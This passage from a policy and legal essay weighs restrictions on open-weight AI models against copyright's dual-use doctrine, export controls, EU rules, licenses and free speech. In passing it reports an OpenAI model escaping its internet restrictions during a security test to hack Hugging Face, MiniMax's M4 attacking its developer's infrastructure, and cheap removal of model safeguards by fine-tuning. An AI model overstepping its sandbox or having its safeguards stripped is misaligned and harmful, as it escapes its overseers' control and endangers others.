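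Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". An article in the legal publication Lawfare notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Zhou explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts what American companies may supply to named foreign organizations. Zhou describes technical defenses against distillation and bans on government purchases as the main alternatives to a general ban.

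Adding a developer to the Entity List would not take its models out of circulation. Zhipu was already on the list when it released a model that worried the House committees, and Americans could still download it. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are used, sharing information about threats and punishing distillation.

Restrictions on chips might have more effect than restrictions on copying released models, because they slow the development of new ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access. That delay would give defenders more time, but it would slow useful models as much as dangerous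 ones.

Two articles in the national security journal Just Security criticize restrictions on American models. One predicts that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would drive the rest of the world to Chinese models. The other warns that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about misuse within the United States. Both points are reasonable, though the first depends on China continuing to publish its models.

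### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

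But the draft is lenient toward open publication. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that companies that open-source restricted AI technology would get automatic licenses, in most cases as soon as they reported the export. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. They also would not cover access through an online interface, an exemption that AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions too. Washington's June directive to Anthropic, by contrast, restricted that kind of access.

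The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but only restrict technology that helps find software flaws. Defenders need to find flaws too, so this resembles a design test with a lighter rule for the more dual-use product. The line may be hard to draw, because a model that is good at finding flaws is often good at exploiting them.

Public comment closed on November 15, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), and the ministries announced an interim registration requirement for these exports. Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), written two months before the draft, that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. The draft mostly keeps that choice open. Automatic licensing does not stop anyone today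 but would give officials a procedure they could tighten later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly concludes that Beijing is showing it could shut off the supply without doing so now.

Some Chinese companies have themselves become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in early December DeepSeek announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model after finding that M4 could chain software flaws to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. It planned to offer those abilities only to approved Chinese research institutions. Ma's article appeared in a state-owned newspaper with an interest in making Chinese developers look responsible, but MiniMax had little reason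 to invent such an embarrassing result.

### European rules for publishers and modifiers

The European Union has the most detailed rules now in force. Its AI Act applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model that poses such risk must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and protect it against cyberattacks, even if the weights are public.

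Below that level, developers who use a free and open-source license are exempt from some of the paperwork, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify under the Act, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, modify and share the model. A license that forbids commercial use does not qualify. De Gregorio worried that "open-source" might also mean publishing the training data itself, which would exclude most open-weight models, but the Act does not require this.

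Under the Act, a person who modifies a model can also become responsible for it. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, someone who fine-tuned it would need to use more than 10^25 operations to take on a developer's duties, and those duties would cover only the changes.

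That threshold protects the many people who make small, harmless adaptations. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computing power, so the most dangerous modifications fall far below the threshold. SB 1047 would have left the original developer with a duty of care in such cases. In Europe, the original developer has a similar duty only if the model poses systemic risk. For smaller models, the law mostly has to rely on rules about the finished product and on punishing whoever causes harm.

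The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognizes that developers can't monitor open-weight models after release. It instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing developers' duties in August 2026.

### How far behind are open models?

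The case for waiting is stronger when open models are far behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Newer evidence suggests that the lag has shortened for at least some dangerous abilities.

In July 2026, American and British government testers still rated the offensive cyber abilities of leading Chinese models as significantly behind, according to Webster. But by September, the House Homeland Security Committee reports, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

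The comparison came from an American company that competes with Zhipu, and it covered one ability rather than the models' overall quality. The US standards agency NIST made the more limited finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far. Even so, five months' warning is very short for a government that has to write rules or a hospital that has to replace old software.

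### Evidence on marginal risk

A powerful open model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help from a hosted model or an earlier open one. The comparison with Mythos Preview matters because ordinary attackers could not use that model, so a downloadable equivalent gave them something new. The more cautious closed developers are about releasing their models, the more risk an equally capable open model adds.

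There is also evidence of actual misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that open models can play a part in serious crimes, but it is unclear how much the model mattered, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded with older tools or a hosted model.

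Tests of knowledge are weaker evidence. De Gregorio describes one in which DeepSeek's R1 model correctly answered more than 90 percent of questions about offensive hacking. A student could pass a similar exam without being able to hack into a bank's network, and a good textbook contains many of the same answers.

Open models help defenders as well. A small company can use one to look for flaws in its own code without sending that code to anyone else. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. But attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find and fix every flaw and install the updates. A new ability can therefore help attackers first, even if defenders gain more from it in the long run.

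Gomes also argues that restrictions may push people toward foreign providers and unsupervised tools. His evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions they dislike, but not that they would find a good substitute for an unreleased model.

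### Safeguards after modification

Safeguards built into an open-weight model do not reliably survive modification. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that people could remove them within minutes and that existing techniques to prevent tampering were insufficient. The House committee puts the cost of removing them from Zhipu's much larger model at a few thousand dollars.

Fine-tuning can compromise the safety training of hosted models too. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, researchers did this to an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by screening its customers' training data or withdrawing the service, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no similar remedy.

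Leaving dangerous abilities out of the published model, as MiniMax apparently tried to do with M4, might work better than training the model to refuse. Henderson and Lemley wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that there was still no reliable way to prevent harmful modification, though researchers were trying to make such modification harder and more expensive. A safeguard that raises the cost from $20 to $200,000 would stop many people, but probably not a government or a large criminal group.

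### Applying the four tests

The four tests from copyright law produce different results for three kinds of product: a general open-weight model, a fine-tuning library (software that trains a model further on whatever data the user supplies), and a package that its supplier offers mainly to strip safeguards from other people's models. Applying the tests to AI means using them to assess harmful use instead of infringement.

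| Test | General open-weight model | General fine-tuning library | Safeguard-stripping package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Share of use | Probably passes, but nobody can measure it | Probably passes, but nobody can measure it | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Design | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| Intent | Passes unless the supplier encourages harm | Passes unless the supplier encourages harm | Depends on what the supplier says and does |

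The capability test gives the clearest answers, but nearly everything passes it. A general model and a fine-tuning library have substantial lawful uses. Even the stripping package has some, since safety researchers need to know how easily safeguards fail, and a crime novelist may want a model that doesn't refuse to describe a poisoning. The test therefore can't distinguish the package from the library.

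The share-of-use test works poorly for rare but severe misuse. Suppose a million people download a model and 50 use it for cyberattacks. The harmful share is 0.005 percent, far below any threshold a court would plausibly choose, yet one of those attacks might shut down a hospital. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 percent would not help, because a court would then have to ban many ordinary products.

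Nobody could measure what share of a tool's use is harmful. The operator of a download site can count downloads but can't see what people do with the file, and one download might supply a company with 10,000 employees. The maker of a fine-tuning library knows even less, since it may not know which models people train. For a package that strips safeguards from models, the share depends on the definition of harm. Nearly all use is harmful if removing a safeguard counts as harm, but most might be harmless curiosity if only a later crime counts.

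The design test is the only one that usually separates the package from the other products. The package is made to remove safeguards, whereas a general model is not built mainly for crime, and a fine-tuning library works the same way on medieval French as on malicious code. As with DVD software, though, the supplier could describe the package's purpose more broadly, perhaps as research or as giving users control over their own computers. A legislature could settle this by defining the forbidden purpose, but it would first have to decide that removing a safeguard is wrong in itself. Copyright law has not made that decision, since the Copyright Office thought that AI safeguards were probably not access controls.

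A rule that gives a clear answer may still be ineffective. A general fine-tuning library can often do the same job as the package, so banning the package would mainly remove a convenience. The ban might deter people with little skill, but it would do much less to stop a determined criminal. Extending it to the library would take an essential tool away from hospitals, universities and companies.

The intent test works if a supplier advertises harm, whether by selling the package as a way to get help with ransomware or by promoting a general model that way. The same package would be much harder to challenge if the supplier instead included a page of advice for safety researchers. After the Cox ruling, knowing that some customers cause harm would not make a supplier liable under copyright's version of the test. Intent is also unrelated to severity, so a university that publishes a dangerous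 model in good faith passes the test however much damage follows.

None of the four tests measures how bad the worst outcome might be, which SB 1047 and the European rules are meant to address. Both use computing power as a rough substitute for danger. A developer can calculate it before release, but Newsom's objection applies, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. NTIA's approach of testing abilities directly is a better fit, as long as the tests happen before the developer publishes the weights.

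Picker's continuing duty to redesign products can't change copies people have already downloaded, but a similar duty could apply to companies that still have some control, such as download sites and cloud providers. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, and Khawam thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints. This is more promising for the largest models than for small ones, which people can run on their own laptops without renting machines. At one byte per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users would have to rent machines from a company that can refuse them.

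### Are model weights speech?

Any American law restricting the publication of weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In Universal City Studios v. Corley, the court accepted that DVD decryption code was speech but upheld the ban because of what the code did. Lawyers disagree about whether weights deserve even that much protection.

Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn how DVD encryption works by reading DeCSS, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

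By contrast, another Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and model how people express themselves. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, and few restrictions would survive. People who publish weights may also be communicating a scientific result that other researchers can examine and test.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It argues that a chatbot's answers are not really messages from one human to another, since the chatbot's developers and users may reject what it says. But it does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection at all.

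Rozenshtein has the better argument about most safety rules. A limit on publishing a model that can build cyberattack tools concerns what the model can do, much as the ban on DeCSS concerned what that program could do. If the government restricted a model because it criticized the president or gave unwelcome answers about history, the law would instead target ideas, and it should not matter that those ideas came from model weights.

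Requiring permission before publication would raise a separate problem, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make speech subject to official approval. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle accepts that the status of weights under the First Amendment is unclear, but thinks any licensing system should include its protections anyway.

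His advice is sensible. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in 1965, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. For AI, this would mean publishing the criteria for refusing a license, setting a short deadline and letting the developer appeal. These protections would be useful even if weights are not speech, because they would make it harder for officials to favor friendly companies. The unpublished federal review framework would not meet that standard if the government made it compulsory.

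### What licenses can forbid

Developers often try to control misuse themselves through license terms, which might forbid using a model for weapons, fraud or sexual images of real people. This seems an attractive compromise because it prohibits abuse while still letting anyone download the model.

Most popular open-weight models come without an acceptable-use policy. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 106, or 21.2 percent, had one, while 61.4 percent had permissive licenses that let people do almost anything. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' pages and licenses don't mention it. A user who downloads Qwen under a permissive license could reasonably say they never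 agreed to that policy.

Even a clearly written condition may be hard to enforce. An open-source license normally works because the developer owns a copyright, so anyone who breaks the conditions is copying without permission. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights, because the weights may be purely functional products of an automatic process. If so, a license to use them has much less force.

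A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but courts are often skeptical of terms that users had no real notice of, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana downloads a model, accepts its terms and gives a copy to Ben, who never sees the terms and uses the model for fraud. The developer might have a claim against Ana for sharing the file, but probably not against Ben. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law doesn't protect.

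The developer also has to find out about the misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the license prohibited it. Meta could not cut off access to the models and was unlikely to win a lawsuit in China. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, even though people had openly used image models to make fake nudes of real women. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that made such images that year, but he sued on the public's behalf, not to enforce a model's license.

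Some laws nevertheless rely on licenses. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to make licensees preserve hidden labels in AI-generated content, and to revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. Revocation can work against a business customer that depends on the provider's servers, but if someone already has the weights, it does little more than make continued use unlawful in principle.

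License terms still have some value. A large company with a legal department will usually obey them, and a download site can cite them when it removes a modified model. But they restrain the users who were least likely to cause harm, and they can also discourage researchers from testing a model in ways its developer dislikes. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute applies to Ben as well as Ana, and a prosecutor can enforce it without owning a copyright in the model.

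## How far lessons from copyright carry over to AI misuse

Leaving a tool on sale and punishing its misuse makes most sense when someone can repair the harm afterwards. This is usually possible in copyright cases, where a film studio that loses sales can sue for money. Part of the studio's loss isn't a loss to society, because the person who copied the film got to watch it. Years of heavy copying might leave studios with less money to make films, but this would happen slowly enough for Congress to respond.

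The worst misuses of AI would differ from copyright infringement. If someone used a model to help spread a disease or shut down hospitals, damages would not bring back the people who died, and the attacker probably couldn't pay a billion-dollar judgment anyway. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for a hostile government.

Publishing a model's weights adds to the problem because a developer who later discovers a danger can't take the model back. The studios couldn't take back DeCSS either, but it cost them at most some sales, and they continued to sell DVDs. A model that helped amateurs make a weapon would remain available to attackers as long as anyone kept a copy. American export rules have not restricted published weights for this reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But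 Major Questions Remain*.

### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, examine when the risk of misuse justifies restricting what people can do with AI. They divide misuse into stages, in which someone obtains a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. To counter fraudulent emails, for example, a developer could stop its model from writing them, an email provider could filter them out, or the police could arrest the sender.

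They think it is usually better to act at the later stages, because people know more by then. A question about how to break into a network might come from a criminal or from someone hired to protect it, and the model's developer often can't tell which. A detective investigating an emptied bank account has much more evidence. So far, this agrees with the Betamax majority's preference for leaving general-purpose products alone.

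But Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability if later measures are too weak, the potential harm is high, and it can be restricted without losing too much lawful use. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example. Defending against them is very difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to limit who gets them. They also mention DeepNude, a nudification app. Banning such an app loses almost nothing of value, so a ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

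Their example of a drug-discovery program is a harder case. The program, MegaSyn, normally penalized molecules likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only as hosted services, with a filter on highly toxic results and an approval process for researchers who need them. However, MegaSyn's developers built it from public data and software, so a determined chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls on chemicals and on companies that synthesize them probably matter more. Somebody has to make a toxic molecule before it can poison anyone, so regulators can still intervene at that stage. Copyright owners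 have no similar opportunity, because a pirate who has decrypted a film needs no rare ingredients to copy it.

The paper multiplies two ratios to compare the harm a restriction prevents with the lawful value it destroys. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of lawful use. The second is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on lawful use. (One sentence in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the equation is clear.) If the product is more than 1, the harm prevented is greater than the value destroyed.

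Suppose a tool does half as much harm as good, which makes the first ratio 0.5. A restriction that cuts misuse by 40 percent and lawful use by 10 percent has a second ratio of 4. The product is 2, so the restriction prevents two dollars of harm for each dollar of value lost. If it instead cut misuse by 10 percent and lawful use by 40 percent, the product would be 0.125, and eight dollars of value would be lost for each dollar of harm prevented. Anderljung and Hazell name the inputs to this calculation but don't estimate them for any real tool.

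### Rare disasters and common losses

If its misuse is severe enough, a program that is rarely misused can do more harm per use, on average, than one that is usually misused. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of the uses of a copying program are infringing, and each infringing use costs a copyright owner $5. The expected harm, or average harm per use, is 0.9 × $5, or $4.50. Now suppose that one in ten million uses of an AI model causes a disaster costing $1 billion, and every other use is harmless. The expected harm is $1 billion divided by ten million, or $100 per use.

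| | Copying program | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of uses | 90% | 0.00001% |
| Cost of each harmful use | $5 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per use | $4.50 | $100 |
| Capability test | Probably passes | Passes |
| Share-of-use test | Fails | Passes |

A restriction on the model that prevented a tenth of the harm would save $10 per use. The restriction would be worthwhile if it cost lawful users an average of $2 per use in delays and lost opportunities, but not if it cost them $30. Even a perfectly effective ban on the copying program could save no more than $4.50 per use.

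The capability test can't distinguish between these products, because both probably have substantial lawful uses. The copying program's position is slightly doubtful, since the justices in Grokster disagreed about whether 10 percent lawful use is enough. The share-of-use test would restrict the copying program and allow the model, even though the program does less than a twentieth as much expected harm. Severity can therefore justify restricting a tool that almost everybody uses lawfully, which neither test allows.

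But this conclusion depends on the figures, and nobody knows the real ones. If the disaster happened once in ten billion uses instead of once in ten million, the expected harm would be 10 cents per use and the restriction would save only one cent. Past use gives limited evidence of the true rate. Even if it were one in ten million, there would be a better than one-in-three chance that the first ten million uses would pass without a disaster. A billion safe uses would practically rule out that rate for one model, but would be much weaker evidence about a more capable model released the following year.

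The share of harm that a restriction would prevent is just as uncertain. A tenth might be far too high if attackers could easily switch to another model, which is why NTIA focused on marginal risk. The lawful value is also hard to predict, as it was for the video recorder, which led to a market for prerecorded films.

Some lawful uses also prevent disasters. Suppose one use of the model in twenty million finds and fixes a software flaw that would otherwise have caused $1 billion of damage. Those discoveries are worth an average of $50 per use. A restriction that blocked a fifth of them would lose $10 per use, which would cancel everything it saved.

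The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally skeptical of regulation, objected more broadly in its comments on draft government guidance about AI misuse that virtually any tool, including encryption, is "dual use". It argued that regulators should focus on demonstrable harms or, failing that, marginal risk. It wanted courts to decide responsibility case by case, usually by considering who could prevent the harm most cheaply.

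ICLE is right that reasoning from expected harm has no clear limit, since anyone who wants to ban a product can imagine a large enough disaster. But waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor policy if the first incident could kill many people. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release largely avoids both problems. ICLE's standard also supports holding developers partly responsible, since withholding dangerous weights may be the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

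### Defenders, attackers and substitutes

The main reply to the argument from severity is that restrictions also take tools away from the people trying to prevent the harm. Security professionals made this argument in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 of them had signed a protest letter within two days. They complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

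Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said officials seemed alarmed that Fable could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a software flaw is real. It can help an attacker break in, but it also helps the software's owner understand what to fix. Stamos said only Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models could turn these demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

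In an August 2026 essay for CEPA, a policy institute, the consultant Brian Williamson described how an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during a security test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked a commercial AI model to help with its defense, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. It then investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. The safeguards came from a company rather than a law, but a law requiring them in every model would have left Hugging Face worse off.

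This reply is much stronger for software than for weapons that harm people directly. A programmer who finds a flaw can repair it and send the repair to every user. A list of toxins might help researchers develop antidotes, but that could take years, and the antidotes would still have to reach victims in time.

Critics also argue that attackers will get the same capability elsewhere. The letter's signatories said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the work that had worried the government. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that other models would match Mythos and Fable within months, and open-source models slightly later.

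If he was right, a restriction could delay misuse by only months. That might still be valuable if hospitals and water companies used the time to repair their systems. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly describes a limited time to strengthen defenses before AI attacks become far more common. But a delay achieves little if the restriction also keeps defenders from using the tools they need for the repairs.

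There is some tension in the security professionals' position. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes them describing these models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If attackers could easily use Kimi instead, defenders could presumably have done the same and lost little. The complaint makes most sense if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. This is plausible, since a bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, and criminals aren't bound by such rules.

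A related objection is that restrictions bind only people who obey the law. Section 1201, for example, removed commercial DVD copiers, but the free decryption code survived. This objection is weaker for violent misuse than for film piracy. Stopping nine film pirates out of ten may achieve almost nothing, because the tenth can supply everyone. With violent misuse, each additional attacker usually adds to the harm, so stopping some of them helps even if others get through. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about people who might train their own toxin models. But if someone leaks the weights of a restricted model, the situation becomes much more like film piracy.

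One compromise is to give trusted defenders access before everyone else. In May 2026, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) asked the National Cyber Director to expand "controlled defensive access" to AI systems that find software flaws. Anthropic already gave vetted organizations early access to its Mythos models through a program called Project Glasswing. Gomes expects restrictions to push fewer people toward unmonitored tools if the government also subsidizes access to monitored ones.

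This approach works only for hosted models. It also tends to favor large companies over small ones and independent researchers, who may have trouble proving they deserve trust.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to restrict dual-use software for reasons of security rather than copyright. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control for export. In 2013 it added tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defenses to take data or change how the device works. Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software* explains that the entry covered products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with related technology, but not the intrusion software itself. The aim was to make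 it harder for bad actors to acquire tools for surveillance and cyberattacks.

The entry was a form of design test, and each country had to write it into its own law. The American draft appeared in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a license to export these products anywhere except Canada, with very few exceptions. The draft expressly included penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and proprietary research on software flaws. Officials would normally have refused a license for anything with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

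Suppose an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's router and wrote a program to demonstrate it. Under the draft, she might have needed a license to send the company her unpublished work. She might also have needed one to show it to a foreign colleague in her own office, because export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments. Many people objected that the definitions covered more than the government intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the controls on technology could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague and said the department's FAQ had not fixed it. Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye also criticized the draft, and the department withdrew it in late July, according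 to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

Some campaigners thought the alarm was unjustified. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls did not restrict research into exploits (methods of using flaws) or even their sale. The negotiators may have intended this, but the American draft specifically mentioned research on exploitation, and researchers who face penalties have to follow the text.

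The United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries, and in December 2017 they agreed to narrow the entry to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software and to exclude products that only deliver basic software updates. They also excluded technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, so the researcher could send her work to the German company without a license.

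The American rule appeared in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). It created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows exports to most countries without an application. But an exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. This is stricter than the intent test in copyright law, under which knowledge of misuse is not enough. According to Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022), the department moved the starting date from January to March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

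The exception is complicated. It lets a private bank in China receive a penetration-testing program, but a Chinese software company generally can't unless the purpose is to report a flaw or respond to an attack. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and says it will probably help with only a narrow range of exports. The department estimated that the whole rule would lead to 170 extra license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That estimate excludes the time exporters spend working out whether they need a license, and it doesn't measure whether the rule prevented any attacks.

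Several problems with section 1201 therefore recurred in the export rule, even though it addressed harm to security rather than to copyright. A test based on what a tool was designed to do covered defenders' products as well as attackers', because both break into systems. Researchers again feared they would need permission for ordinary work, and the permission they eventually received was hard to interpret. The rule also exempts published software, so a company has to check its customers before exporting a commercial testing product, while anyone can download a free program that does much the same thing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment that inspectors can track by serial number.

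The government corrected the intrusion software rule more thoroughly than Congress has corrected section 1201. The changes protect people who supply tools and technology as well as those who use them, and nobody has to petition for renewal every three years. One likely reason is that the critics and the government both wanted better security, so the critics could argue that the draft rule would damage what it was supposed to protect. A researcher who objects to section 1201 is instead asking copyright owners to accept some risk for someone else's benefit.

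Eight years is a long time to wait for a rule about a dangerous AI model, but the Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026. It used an "is informed" letter under export law, which, according to Lawfare, can impose a license requirement on a company immediately and without public comment. Critics stopped the 2015 draft before it affected anyone, whereas in 2026 users lost access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

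The letter was also broader than its apparent legal basis. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreign nationals in general. Handing over a model's unpublished weights probably counts as an export, but the essay argues that answering a user's question over the internet probably does not, because the user never sees the weights or code.
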